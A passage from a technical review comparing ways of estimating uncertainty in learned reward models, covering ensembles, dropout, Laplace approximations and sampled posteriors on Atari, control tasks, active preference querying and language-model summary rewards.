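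Banerjee and colleagues attribute the differences between reward models partly to the small amount of preference data and partly to random optimisation. But their ten models had the same data, so the shortage of data could produce disagreement only by allowing different random seeds to lead to different reward models. Two networks that fit the data equally well but give the highest reward to different behaviour are evidence of reward ambiguity, even if they differ only because of their random seeds.

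Two networks fit the data equally well only if their average losses are very close. If one network's average loss over 100 comparisons is 0.05 higher than another's, the data are $e^5$, or about 150, times less probable under it. Unless the prior strongly favours that network, its disagreement with the other reflects poor training more than uncertainty about the judge. With tens of thousands of comparisons, much smaller gaps in loss are decisive in theory, though errors in the Bradley-Terry model make such odds overconfident. Similar accuracy on held-out comparisons is therefore weak evidence that two networks are equally plausible.

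Fixing the initial weights and varying only the order of the data can also help, because it separates the seed's two roles. Order contains no prior information about the judge, so the spread it causes is more likely to be pure noise than the spread caused by initial weights. In the two-feature example, order has no effect after convergence. In a deep network, though, a different order can lead to another solution that fits just as well, and the same argument about fit applies.

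Resampling has to follow how the data arose. In Bayesian REX, the 66 preference labels came from ranking 12 demonstrations, so one should resample the demonstrations. Treating the 66 pairs as independent would overstate the evidence. In T-REX's simulated-robot experiments, each network learned from its own random set of 5,000 fragment pairs, but all the pairs came from one set of ranked demonstrations, in some cases only nine. With enough pairs, the variation due to which pairs were chosen would vanish, even though nine demonstrations would still leave a lot undetermined.

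### Adding data that resolve the ambiguity

A more direct test adds data about the feature in question and checks whether the spread falls. In the example, 100 comparisons that vary only in feature 2, with the same 80–20 split, would reduce the posterior standard deviation of $w_2$ from 1 to 0.24. Another 100 comparisons about feature 1 would leave it at 1. A good surrogate's spread on $w_2$ should likewise fall with the first kind of data but not with the second. If both kinds reduce it equally, the cause is probably something other than the information in the labels, such as extra training steps.

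The test should also check how far the mean moves. An ensemble with weight decay starts with no spread on $w_2$, so the new data can't reduce it. But its mean jumps from 0 to 1.3, which shows that the earlier certainty was unjustified. For a well-calibrated surrogate, the mean should typically move by an amount consistent with the earlier spread. One jump is weak evidence about whether the spread was the right size, so the test needs many different untested features or behaviours.

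More demonstrations of the same kind may not resolve any of the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues show that demonstrations of the same reward under two discount rates, or in two sufficiently different environments, usually determine the reward up to a constant. This works because a single policy mixes the immediate reward with the value of what comes later, and changing the environment or the discount rate changes the mixture. If the two environments are nearly the same, small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues conclude that most kinds of data from one environment leave similar ambiguities, so a second environment may help more than a second kind of data.

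Some variation should remain no matter how much data there is. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2026) treats the reward as random. A robot handling a fragile object, for example, may get different results from the same action in the same state. Standard Bayesian methods assume a fixed reward and describe uncertainty about what it is. If the real reward varies, a posterior that narrows to a single function can be right about the average reward without describing the variation.

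### Training for longer

Unfinished optimisation is the easiest kind of training noise to test for, since one can continue training and see whether the spread falls. In the example, the spread on $w_1$ between seeds goes to zero with further training, while the spread on $w_2$ stays the same if there is no weight decay. The earlier spread on $w_1$ therefore came from stopping early. Zero spread doesn't mean that the data determine $w_1$ exactly, since its posterior standard deviation is still 0.24.

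Noise from stopping training early can resemble real uncertainty. If the options in each comparison differ by only 0.1 in feature 2, rather than by 1, the loss has a hundredth of the curvature along $w_2$, and gradient descent needs about 100 times as many steps for $w_2$ to converge. Networks whose training stops early then disagree most about the features with the weakest evidence, as samples from a posterior would. But the size of their disagreement depends on the number of training steps and has no fixed relation to the width of the posterior.

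A fall in the spread can also be misleading. Weight decay eventually removes disagreement about an untested feature. Unanimous labels have a similar effect on a tested feature, because without a penalty the loss keeps falling as the weight grows. If two networks start with $w_1$ at −1 and 1, they differ by only 0.04 once gradient descent has taken both to about 4.6. But ten unanimous comparisons are almost as probable under a weight of 5 as under a weight of 10, so the spread is small even though the data barely constrain the weight.

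## Comparisons with a sampled posterior

The two-feature example had an exact posterior to check each method against. A deep network's posterior has no exact formula, and the nearest equivalent is a very long run of MCMC. Most comparisons of this kind use classifiers trained on labelled examples. Brown and colleagues made such a comparison for learned rewards, using ranked demonstrations of five Atari games.

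### Classifiers and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

The reference that took the most computation is for an image classifier. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) sampled all the weights of a 20-layer network with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a form of MCMC. HMC treats the weights as the position of a particle and simulates its motion over the loss surface, so a proposal can move a long way and still have a good chance of acceptance. Each sample took about 70,000 gradient steps on the full training set, and the three chains together used as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the data.

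Izmailov and colleagues compared HMC's average predictions with those of cheaper methods on two measures. Agreement is the share of test images for which both methods give the highest probability to the same class. Total variation is half the summed absolute difference between the two sets of class probabilities, averaged over images, and ranges from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions with no overlap. Seligmann and colleagues later scored dropout and the last-layer Laplace approximation against the same HMC samples.

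| Method | Agreement, Izmailov and colleagues | Total variation, same study | Agreement, Seligmann and colleagues | Total variation, same study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another HMC chain | 94.0% | 0.074 | | |
| Single network | 85.5% | 0.190 | 90.6% | 0.172 |
| Deep ensemble | 91.5% | 0.115 | 92.3% | 0.144 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | | | 92.0% | 0.132 |
| Last-layer Laplace | | | 90.6% | 0.169 |
| Ensemble of dropout networks | | | 93.0% | 0.116 |

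If the distance between separate HMC chains is the best achievable, the 50-network ensemble of Izmailov and colleagues closed about two thirds of the gap between a single network and the posterior. It also came closer to the posterior than a standard form of variational inference, which scored 0.136. In the later study, dropout was slightly closer to the posterior than the ensemble on total variation and slightly further away on agreement. The last-layer Laplace approximation barely changed the single network's predictions.

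The networks in the later study were more accurate than the HMC reference, which complicates the result for dropout. A single network classified 92.5% of the test images correctly and the ensemble 94.4%, compared with 90.3% for HMC. The single networks that Izmailov and colleagues trained reached only 83.4%. A more accurate classifier has to differ from HMC on some images, so part of its distance from HMC comes from how it was trained rather than how it handles uncertainty. On the most heavily corrupted images, the total variation distance from HMC was 0.277 for dropout and 0.310 for the ensemble, but dropout classified 63% of those images correctly, HMC 59% and the ensemble 73%. Dropout may have come closer to HMC partly because it made about as many mistakes.

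Izmailov and colleagues found that ensembles were consistently more robust to image corruption than HMC, and that under heavy corruption even a single ordinary network did better than HMC. How well a posterior predicts depends on its prior and likelihood, and people choose Gaussian priors over weights mainly for convenience. A surrogate that differs from a reward model's posterior could therefore give better predictions about unfamiliar behaviour than the posterior does, and a close match wouldn't guarantee good predictions.

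Some researchers also doubt the reference itself. Izmailov and colleagues used a standard diagnostic that compares the variation between chains with the variation within them. About 91% of the predicted probabilities passed, but some of the weights clearly failed. Seligmann and colleagues note that critics have questioned the samples because the chains differ too much from one another. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) repeat this doubt in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*.

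For reward models, the most serious limitation is that both measures compare average predictions. If every network in an ensemble predicts 50% and the posterior is split evenly between 95% and 5%, the total variation between their average predictions is zero, even though the ensemble captures none of the posterior's epistemic uncertainty.

### Joint predictions on synthetic data

Predictions for several inputs at once can reveal this kind of error, as in the earlier example of a judge whose attitude to length is unknown. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark based on such predictions. It generated labels from random networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 50 units, so the true label probabilities were known. Each method trained on between 1 and 1,000 labelled points, at three levels of label noise. Its score was the KL divergence from the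 true probabilities to its predictions, for one label and for ten labels together, with lower scores being better.

| Method | One label | Ten labels |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Ensemble with random priors | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Stochastic-gradient MCMC | 0.122 | 0.947 |

A single network treats the ten labels as independent, so its loss for ten labels should be ten times its loss for one, apart from sampling error. The ensemble and dropout did hardly any better, so the disagreement among their members added almost nothing to the joint predictions. Adding random priors closed 84% of the gap between the single network and the MCMC sampler. The sampler needed orders of magnitude more computation than the other methods, even on these tiny problems.

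Osband and colleagues also tested the methods on decisions, leaving out the MCMC sampler because it would have needed far too much computation. In each of 50,000 rounds, an agent drew one function from its surrogate posterior and chose the best of 1,000 options under that function. The reward an agent lost through poor choices correlated strongly with its score for predicting ten labels, but not significantly with its score for predicting one. This suggests that tests of single predictions are a poor guide to which surrogates lead to good decisions.

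The benchmark may favour random priors because its data come from random networks, which resemble the functions that the priors add. The ranking of methods changed little when Osband and colleagues varied the width and unit type of these networks, but every variant was a random network. Human judges may value things that no random network would produce, such as politeness or an accurate citation. However, random priors helped most when training data were scarce. A hundred points easily cover two input dimensions, but a reward model for text or video games always has many directions that the training data do not cover, so the advantage of random priors could be larger there.

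Jordahn and colleagues later tested whether a Laplace approximation around each ensemble member improves on a plain ensemble. They trained 30 networks for each combination of dataset and architecture, using two image datasets, a film-review dataset and a molecule dataset, and combined the networks into ensembles of up to 20. A last-layer Laplace approximation improved the probabilities from a single network, but in ensembles of 10 or 20, the plain version did better on familiar data. The combined methods kept a slight advantage on unfamiliar data, but often made worse predictions on familiar data. In the HMC comparison, adding the last-layer Laplace approximation to an ensemble similarly made little difference, reducing its total variation from 0.144 to 0.142.

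Dropout is still criticized as an approximation to the posterior. *Uncertainty Quantification with the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) describes it as needing little computation but unlikely to converge to the true posterior, and cites earlier work showing that it can produce separate peaks where the posterior has none.

### Policies trained on Atari rewards

In the Atari comparison, Brown and colleagues gave each method the same 12 demonstrations per game, ranked by game score. The demonstrations came from partly trained policies, the best of which played badly. The reference was Bayesian REX, with 200,000 MCMC steps over the 64 weights of its linear head. The ensemble consisted of five T-REX networks trained with different seeds and on different random fragments of the demonstrations. Dropout applied 50 masks to the last layer of one network, at a rate of 0.5.

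They then trained policies on the learned rewards and measured each policy's true game score, averaged over 30 games. For the sampled posterior, they tried both the mean reward and the most probable reward.

| Game | Best demonstration | Posterior mean | Most probable reward | Ensemble | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,504.7 | 5,870.3 | 5,925.0 | 7,243.1 |
| Breakout | 32 | 390.7 | 393.1 | 253.7 | 52.6 |
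| Enduro | 84 | 487.7 | 135.0 | 281.5 | 111.8 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 734.7 | 606.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,118.8 | 961.3 | 1,164.8 | 387.5 |

(An appendix to the paper lists the two posterior columns the other way round. The order here follows the main text, which fits a separate evaluation of the two Enduro policies, with scores of 496.7 and 133.6.)

The sampled posterior was the most consistent, beating the best demonstration in every game. The ensemble did so in four games, and dropout in three. Dropout had the best score in Beam Rider but was far behind in Breakout. The ensemble's 46-point lead in Space Invaders is not meaningful, because scores varied by about 500 points from one play to the next.

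These scores are weak evidence about the spread. A policy trains on one reward signal, so its score depends on whether that signal is good and whether reinforcement learning finds a way to increase it. The ensemble scored zero in Seaquest, for example, but Brown and colleagues had reached 747.3 in the same game with T-REX in their 2019 paper, taking the best of three training runs. The quality of the uncertainty estimates seems unlikely to explain the difference.

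### The do-nothing policy

A more direct test uses the lower tail of the predicted return. Brown and colleagues evaluated a policy that does nothing and four checkpoints of a policy trained on the true score. A cautious user would rank policies by the fifth percentile of their predicted returns, and the do-nothing policy should come last because it scores zero in all five games. The table compares the do-nothing policy with the best of the four checkpoints.

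| Fifth percentile of predicted return | Posterior, best checkpoint | Posterior, do-nothing | Ensemble, best checkpoint | Ensemble, do-nothing | Dropout, best checkpoint | Dropout, do-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 31.5 | −1,557.1 | −304.0 | −5,643.7 | 11.0 | −3,385.7 |
| Breakout | 6.2 | 1.0 | −2,140.0 | −95,987.2 | 28.5 | 3,912.4 |
| Enduro | 192.9 | −31.7 | 270.3 | −3,875.9 | 422.3 | 849.8 |
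| Seaquest | 25.3 | 842.5 | −837.3 | −28,209.7 | 214.2 | 10,478.5 |
| Space Invaders | 63.8 | 3.8 | 9.0 | −311.9 | 15.6 | −8.6 |

Each method has its own scale, so values can be compared only within a method. The ensemble ranked the do-nothing policy below the best checkpoint in all five games, the sampled posterior in four, and dropout in two. Dropout did worst in Breakout and Seaquest, where its fifth percentile for doing nothing was more than 40 times that of the best checkpoint.

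The sampled posterior itself failed in Seaquest. After Brown and colleagues added a single ranked example of the do-nothing policy, that policy's fifth percentile fell from 842.5 to −578.2, while the better checkpoints stayed above the worst one. So the original samples had missed something that could be learned from one demonstration. Brown and colleagues didn't repeat this test with the ensemble or dropout.

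A correct ranking by the fifth percentile isn't always evidence that the spread helped, because ranking by the mean may already give the correct order. The spread helps only when the mean rates doing nothing too highly and the lower tail reverses the order.

| Method | Games where the mean favoured doing nothing | Games where the fifth percentile reversed this |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled posterior | Beam Rider, Breakout, Seaquest | Beam Rider, Breakout |
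| Ensemble | None | None needed |
| Dropout | Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest | Beam Rider |

In every game, the ensemble's mean prediction was already lower for doing nothing than for the best checkpoint, so its perfect record is no evidence that its spread was informative.

The ensemble's fifth percentiles also ranked good policies too low. In Space Invaders, the two policies trained on the sampled posterior's rewards had true scores of 1,143.7 and 928.0, well above any checkpoint's. The ensemble's mean predictions correctly ranked them first, but its fifth percentiles for them were −392.4 and −387.2, which is worse than doing nothing. In Beam Rider, the two best policies had lower fifth percentiles than all four checkpoints. Some of this caution is reasonable, since these policies did things not shown in any demonstration, and the sampled posterior's estimate for its own successful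 policy in Breakout was just as cautious. But in Space Invaders, both the sampled posterior and dropout gave these two policies the highest fifth percentiles.

### Rewards that count steps

In Beam Rider and Seaquest, the do-nothing policy lasts 99,994 steps, compared with about 1,000 to 3,000 for the checkpoints, so a tiny error in the reward per step can outweigh everything else.

With dropout in Breakout, the learned reward was close to a count of steps. The predicted return divided by the number of steps was between 0.051 and 0.061 for all seven policies, although their true scores ranged from 0 to about 400. A policy that survived for 99,994 steps therefore got a very high predicted return. The same was true of the sampled posterior in Seaquest, where all five policies had a mean predicted reward of between 0.023 and 0.025 per step.

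Step counting could arise because better players usually survive longer. Brown and colleagues trained the dropout network on complete demonstrations, so it could fit much of the ranking by rewarding survival. They also used complete demonstrations to sample the head weights in Bayesian REX, and rejected any reward that gave the worst demonstration a negative return. That rule excludes rewards that are negative throughout ordinary play, and such rewards would have penalized a policy that survives without scoring.

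In four of the five games, the ensemble's training labels could not determine a constant added to the reward at every step. Brown and colleagues trained the ensemble with the code from their 2019 T-REX experiments, which compared fragments of equal length, between 50 and 100 observations, in every game except Enduro. They subtracted each network's average return for the weakest checkpoint, but this removes the constant only for games of the same length.

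The effect is large enough to change the result. In Beam Rider, the ensemble's mean prediction was 1,000 points lower for doing nothing than for the weakest checkpoint, and 282 points higher for the best checkpoint than for the weakest. If every network had predicted 0.02 more reward per step, the training loss would have been the same, but doing nothing would have been about 970 points above the weakest checkpoint and the best checkpoint only about 310. The good ranking by the mean was therefore partly luck. The fifth percentile would still have been lowest for doing nothing, because the networks disagreed about it by thousands of points. That disagreement reflects real ambiguity, since the constant affects whether survival is worthwhile, but the size of the disagreement depends on initialisation and training.

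The do-nothing policy's run in Breakout also differed in length between methods, at 7,000 steps for the sampled posterior and 99,994 for the other two. The screen barely changes when a policy never releases the ball, so its predicted return should grow in proportion to the number of steps. Over 99,994 steps, the sampled posterior's fifth percentile of 1.0 would become about 14, which is above the best checkpoint's 6.2. With a run of the same length, the sampled posterior would probably have failed in Breakout too. Its spread would then have corrected the mean only in Beam Rider, where dropout's spread also did.

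Enduro gives the fairest comparison of the five games, because the do-nothing policy and the two weakest checkpoints all lasted about 3,322 steps. Here the sampled posterior and the ensemble rated doing nothing below every checkpoint, while dropout rated it above all of them, on both the mean and the fifth percentile, so unequal episode length can't explain all of dropout's failures.

Length also explains most of the methods' success with ordinary policies. Dropout's fifth percentiles put the four checkpoints in the correct order in all five games, but a count of steps would have given nearly the same order, since better checkpoints usually survived longer.

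An easy remedy is to compare equal lengths of play. In one test of the sampled posterior, a person played Space Invaders in several deliberate styles. Hiding behind a barrier scored nothing but lasted 938 steps, and its fifth percentile was 39.0. Shooting only some of the aliens scored 315 points in 728 steps, but its fifth percentile was only 25.9. When Brown and colleagues counted only the first 600 steps, shooting correctly ranked above hiding, at 15.0 to 13.8.

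The fifth percentile can still rank policies wrongly when they are compared over equal lengths. Over 2,000 steps of Beam Rider, a policy trained on the learned reward had a fifth percentile of 38.1 and a true score of 649, while one trained on the true score had a fifth percentile of 19.5 and a true score of 2,135.

### Luck in the game and differences in training

The fifth percentile also had a different meaning for the sampled posterior than for the other methods. For the posterior, Brown and colleagues averaged each policy's features over 100 games and then applied the sampled rewards, so the spread came almost entirely from differences between reward functions. For the ensemble and dropout, they pooled the returns from individual games. The variance then has two parts:

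$$\mathrm{Var}(G)=\mathrm{Var}_r\left(\mathbb{E}[G\mid r]\right)+\mathbb{E}_r\left[\mathrm{Var}(G\mid r)\right]$$

Here $G$ is the predicted return of one game and $r$ is the reward function. The first part is uncertainty about the reward. The second is randomness in the game, which would remain even if the reward were known exactly.

The ensemble's results for the weakest checkpoint show the second part on its own. After the subtraction, this checkpoint has an average return of zero under all five networks, so its average no longer varies between them. Its fifth percentile in Breakout was still −506.3, entirely because of variation between games. Five networks are also too few for a meaningful fifth percentile across networks. With 100 games for each network, the lowest 5% is 25 returns, and if one network gives much lower returns than the rest, all 25 come from its worst games.

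Luck can't explain dropout's failures, because extra variance usually lowers the fifth percentile. If Brown and colleagues had averaged over games first, dropout would probably have rated the do-nothing policy at least as highly as it did.

The three methods also differed in how their networks learned features. The encoder for the sampled posterior trained on fragments of demonstrations and on several tasks that needed no labels. The dropout network trained only on complete demonstrations, without these tasks. Brown and colleagues also tested Bayesian REX with an encoder trained only on the rankings, and its policies still scored about 390 and 410 in Breakout. The extra tasks therefore don't explain why dropout scored only 52.6. Training on complete demonstrations might explain it, because the network can then learn from their length. The experiment can't separate this from the effect of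 dropout itself.

The comparison is therefore better evidence about three complete ways of training a reward model than about three approximations to one posterior. It shows that dropout can give very low uncertainty for a reward that is badly wrong, and that a five-network ensemble can give estimates so cautious that they rank doing nothing above playing well. It can't show how much of either problem would remain if the training were the same.

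Even in a perfectly matched experiment, the sampled posterior would be a limited reference, because the MCMC samples cover only the 64 weights of one head, given one encoder. Each ensemble member has its own encoder, so the members' predictions can differ where the sampled posterior has little spread. If the ensemble's spread is wider, the cause could be training noise or real ambiguity that the sampled posterior misses because its encoder is frozen.

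A cleaner test would be to freeze a single encoder, sample its last layer (the head) by MCMC, and then apply dropout, a Laplace approximation and an ensemble of randomly anchored heads to the same features and the same 66 preferences. Averaging over games and using equal lengths of play would remove the other confounds. With 64 features, the sampling would take minutes on a laptop. The test would leave out uncertainty about the encoder, but it would show whether each method correctly estimates uncertainty about the head.

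### Demonstrations without rankings

None of these comparisons tested ensembles or dropout on unranked demonstrations. A reference posterior is hard to sample in that setting because MCMC must compute the optimal Q-values for every proposed reward. This is feasible in small gridworlds, so one could add ensembles and dropout to the experiments in which Brown and colleagues compared Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning with Bayesian REX. The more recent ValueWalk sampler would make somewhat larger problems feasible.

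To sample the posterior for driving or robot navigation, a planner would have to find a new route for every proposed reward, thousands of times. An ensemble is more practical because each network needs only one training run. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Wulfmeier and colleagues extended to deep networks, adjusts the reward until the planned behaviour visits each kind of state as often as the demonstrator did. If the planner is exact, the ensemble's spread has the same sources as in a preference-trained ensemble, namely the seeds, the data and any unfinished optimisation.

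Adversarial methods avoid exact planning but add a source of noise. They alternate between training a reward network and training a policy. The reward network learns to give the demonstrator's behaviour more reward than the policy's, and the policy learns to earn more reward. The reward network's target therefore changes as the policy changes, and its final weights depend on the policy's history as well as on the demonstrations.

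Suppose the demonstrator chose option A over option B in 75 cases out of 100. Let $w$ be the learned difference in reward, and let the policy choose A with probability $s(u)$, where $s$ is the logistic function. A simple model of the training is

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=\eta\left(0.75-s(u)\right),\qquad \frac{du}{dt}=\kappa\,(w-u)$$

where $\eta$ and $\kappa$ are the learning rates of the reward and the policy. The solution is $w=u=\log 3\approx1.10$. If $\kappa$ is less than three quarters of $\eta$, the policy lags so far behind that $w$ overshoots the solution and oscillates around it before settling down. Two networks that stop at the same time can then be at different points in the oscillation, even though their data are identical and leave no more ambiguity than before.

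Random sampling makes this worse. In practice the reward network is trained on a batch of the policy's actions, not on the true probability $s(u)$. In a batch of 100 actions, the share of A has a standard deviation of about 0.043, and fitting the reward to that batch would shift $w$ by about 0.23, which is as large as the real uncertainty about $w$ from 100 demonstrated choices. Averaging over many batches reduces the noise, but a larger ensemble doesn't, because each member has its own noise.

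Adversarial training may fail altogether in a difficult environment. Brown and colleagues describe adversarial methods as notoriously hard to train and cite work in which these methods failed on Atari games even with near-optimal demonstrations and extensive tuning. In their own tests, generative adversarial imitation learning averaged 0.28 points in Breakout and 0 in Seaquest, although its ten demonstrations were about as good as the best one that T-REX received. Disagreement among several such networks would be very weak evidence of what the demonstrator valued.

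Saving the reward network at several late points in one training run gives a rough measure of this noise. The saved versions share the same demonstrations and initial weights, so any lasting variation between them comes from the training process. If this variation is about as large as the spread between separately trained networks, that spread is only weak evidence that the demonstrations are ambiguous.

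## Tests of whether disagreement predicts error and picks useful questions

Checking an uncertainty estimate against MCMC requires a sampled posterior, which is rarely available for a reward model. Two other tests don't require one. If the spread of predictions reflects the uncertainty left by the data, it should be larger on the comparisons that the reward model gets wrong. Using the spread to choose which comparisons to label next, a form of active learning, should also reduce the number of labels the model needs. This could save a lot of work. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, estimated that labelling 100,000 pairs of summaries, at five minutes each, would take one person more than four years of full-time work.

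All the experiments described here used preferences, mostly from simulated judges, so they provide no direct evidence about surrogates trained on demonstrations.

### Rules for choosing the next question

In the usual set-up, an algorithm scores the pairs in a pool of unlabelled pairs, asks the judge about the pair with the highest score, retrains the reward model and repeats. Let $p_k$ be the probability, according to network $k$, that the judge prefers the first option, and let $\bar p$ be the average over $K$ networks. Variance-based selection scores a pair by the variance of the $p_k$. A cruder version counts votes: if a share $q$ of the networks favour the first option, the score is $q(1-q)$. Information gain is

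$$I=H(\bar p)-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(p_k),\qquad H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The entropy $H$ measures, in bits, how uncertain the judge's answer is. It equals 1 when $p$ is 0.5 and falls to 0 as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. The first term is the total uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the average uncertainty that would remain if we knew which network was right. The difference is how much we learn from the answer, on average, about which network is right.

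The table shows the three scores for four pairs. For each pair, half the networks give the first probability and half give the second.

| Predictions | Variance of votes | Variance of probabilities | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% and 51% | 0.25 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
| 40% and 60% | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.029 |
| 80% and 99% | 0 | 0.009 | 0.083 |
| 5% and 95% | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

Counting votes gives a near-tie the same score as a strong disagreement. Information gain ranks the third pair above the second because the judge's answers on the third pair are less random, even though the networks' probabilities for it vary slightly less. If the judge rejects an option that half the networks rated at 99%, that is strong evidence against those networks.

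Uncertainty sampling is a simpler rule that picks the pair whose average prediction is closest to 50%. It needs only one network, but it may use many labels on pairs whose two options judges find equally good.

### Choosing questions in control tasks

In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Daniel Shin, Anca Dragan and Daniel Brown compared an ensemble of seven networks with dropout on the last layer of a single network. They tried both vote variance and information gain with each. The questions were pairs of clips from existing recordings of mazes, simulated robots and traffic. A simulated judge always preferred the clip with the higher true return. In the mazes, each method started with five random comparisons and added one per round. The researchers then used the learned reward to train policies on the same recordings.

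The researchers first showed that a policy's score often depends little on the reward it learned from. Algorithms that learn from recordings stay close to the recorded behaviour, so they can do well on good recordings whatever the reward. On one set of recordings of a hopping robot, the policy scored 1,152 with the true reward and 1,193 with a constant one. The researchers therefore concentrated on five tasks where policies trained with an uninformative reward did clearly worse.

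On those tasks, the reward models from ensembles and dropout differed only slightly in accuracy on held-out comparisons, although ensembles had seemed much better. The accuracy figures below cover six tasks after ten rounds of questions.

| Selection rule | Better policy than random selection | Higher accuracy than random selection | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | | | 86.1% |
| Ensemble, vote variance | 4 of 5 tasks | 6 of 6 tasks | 91.2% |
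| Ensemble, information gain | 3 of 5 | 5 of 6 | 90.7% |
| Dropout, vote variance | 1 of 5 | 6 of 6 | 90.9% |
| Dropout, information gain | 0 of 5 | 5 of 6 | 87.7% |

(The paper's discussion says that ensemble vote variance beat random selection on all five tasks. Its results table has random selection ahead on the traffic task, by 110.1 to 89.0, where 100 is the score of a policy trained on the true reward.)

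Questions chosen by dropout's vote variance improved accuracy about as much as those chosen by the ensemble's. The gap in policy scores may come mainly from noise in policy training, since each result averages only three seeds. With a different policy-learning algorithm, the small-maze score for the ensemble's vote variance fell from 93.5 to 54.8, while dropout's rose from 88.0 to 102.3. The choice of questions doesn't depend on the policy algorithm, so this reversal is not good evidence about either uncertainty estimate.

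The advantage over random selection also depended on how many labels the model already had. For a simulated running robot, it was largest when the ensemble started with 50 random comparisons, and smaller with 25 or 100. Shin and colleagues suggest that 25 comparisons were too few for the networks' disagreement to be informative, and that 100 were enough to train a good reward model without further help.

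In a small test with people, selecting comparisons by disagreement brought no benefit. Six participants each labelled 100 random comparisons in a maze, and the researchers then used each selection rule to pick 15 of those labels for training. The policies averaged 119.8 with random selection, 117.3 with ensemble vote variance and 105.8 with dropout vote variance. The researchers attribute the lack of benefit to the small pool. When they combined the labels of all six people, however, the ensemble only matched random selection, at 122.6 to 122.5.

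### Five surrogates on twelve tasks

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, ran a larger test on 12 control tasks, with 12 seeds per task. Each method started with eight labelled comparisons and then selected 60 pairs to query from a pool of 150,000. The simulated judge followed the Bradley-Terry model and chose the worse option about 5% to 15% of the time. They mainly measured the average log-likelihood of 3,000 held-out comparisons, which avoids the noise of policy training.

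The comparison included an ensemble of five networks, dropout, a Laplace approximation over all the network's weights, and MCMC over the last layer only. The fifth method, PreferenceEKF, uses an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements. Here the quantity is the network's weights $\theta$, which the method restricts to

$$\theta=Az+\theta_*$$

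where $\theta_*$ is the result of training on the eight starting comparisons, and $z$ is a list of 200 numbers. The columns of $A$ are the main directions in which the weights moved during that training. The method keeps a Gaussian over $z$ with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. Suppose it predicts that the judge will prefer the first option with probability $\hat p$, and the answer is $y$ (1 for yes and 0 for no). The core of the update is

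$$g=\frac{\Sigma h}{h^\top\Sigma h+v},\qquad \mu\leftarrow\mu+g\,(y-\hat p),\qquad \Sigma\leftarrow\Sigma-g\,h^\top\Sigma$$

where $h$ is the gradient of $\hat p$ with respect to $z$, and $v$ is an assumed noise variance, set to 0.07. A surprising answer moves the mean further than an expected one, especially in directions where the model was uncertain. Every answer also reduces the uncertainty along the direction it tested.

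Each update uses only the latest answer, so a run took about 12 minutes, compared with 13 hours for last-layer MCMC. But the method assigns no uncertainty to weight changes outside the 200 directions. With more than 200 dimensions, random directions eventually worked as well as or better than the directions from training.

The next table shows how much each method gained by choosing questions with information gain instead of at random. The score is the normalised area under the learning curve, so faster learning gives a higher score. The last two columns, calculated from the published differences, show scores relative to the Kalman filter with questions chosen by information gain.

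| Method | Gain from choosing | p-value | Score, random questions | Score, chosen questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter | 0.01 | 0.077 | −0.01 | 0 |
| Last-layer MCMC | 0.03 | <0.001 | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| Ensemble | 0.12 | <0.001 | −0.17 | −0.05 |
| Laplace | 0.04 | 0.011 | −0.25 | −0.21 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 | −0.23 | −0.25 |

The ensemble gained most from choosing its questions, but it also had more room to improve, because it did much worse than the Kalman filter when both learned from random questions. Even with chosen questions, it did worse than the Kalman filter did with random ones. The size of the gain is therefore a poor measure of how good a method's spread is.

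Zhou and Biyik also tried vote variance and uncertainty sampling as rules for choosing questions. They conclude that only information gain did at least as well as random selection for all five methods. Dropout did slightly worse with information gain than with random selection, but the difference was not statistically significant. The other two rules did not improve on random selection for the Kalman filter or last-layer MCMC, the two methods that fitted the judge best. The surrogate was the same under every rule, so a poor result from one rule doesn't show that the spread is uninformative.

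Dropout's more basic problem was that it often learned too little from the answers for any choice of questions to help much. In a separate experiment on running time, its final log-likelihood was between −0.61 and −0.82, depending on the number of masks, and was often worse than the −0.69 a model would score by always predicting 50%. Five networks also seem to have been too few for the ensemble, whose log-likelihood in the same experiment improved from −0.52 with 5 networks to −0.31 with 100. The Kalman filter reached −0.22 with only 5 samples.

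The researchers also used preference labels from a crowd of human annotators. All five methods fitted these labels poorly, and none did better with chosen questions than with random ones. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the annotators had different preferences, which a single reward function can't represent. More labels would not remove this disagreement between annotators, so it is a problem for any method that assumes one judge.

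### Correlation with error in language models

Gleave and Irving directly tested whether the spread predicts error. They made each ensemble member by copying a pretrained language model, giving it a new random final layer, and fine-tuning the whole network on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. Most of the ensembles also used 0/2 bootstrap weights.

Real labels don't show the true probability that a judge prefers one summary to another, so the researchers trained one reward model on the full set of human labels and used it as an oracle labeller whose probabilities they knew. They then trained the ensembles on labels sampled from the oracle's predictions. For each held-out comparison, they measured error as the KL divergence between the oracle's probabilities and the ensemble's, and spread as the variance of the members' predictions.

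They then ranked the comparisons by error and by spread, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the rankings, which is 1 if the orders match and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation rose from 0.25 with 3 members to 0.36 with 42. Bootstrapping raised it slightly, but not significantly. Gleave and Irving called the estimates low quality and suspected that the members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model.

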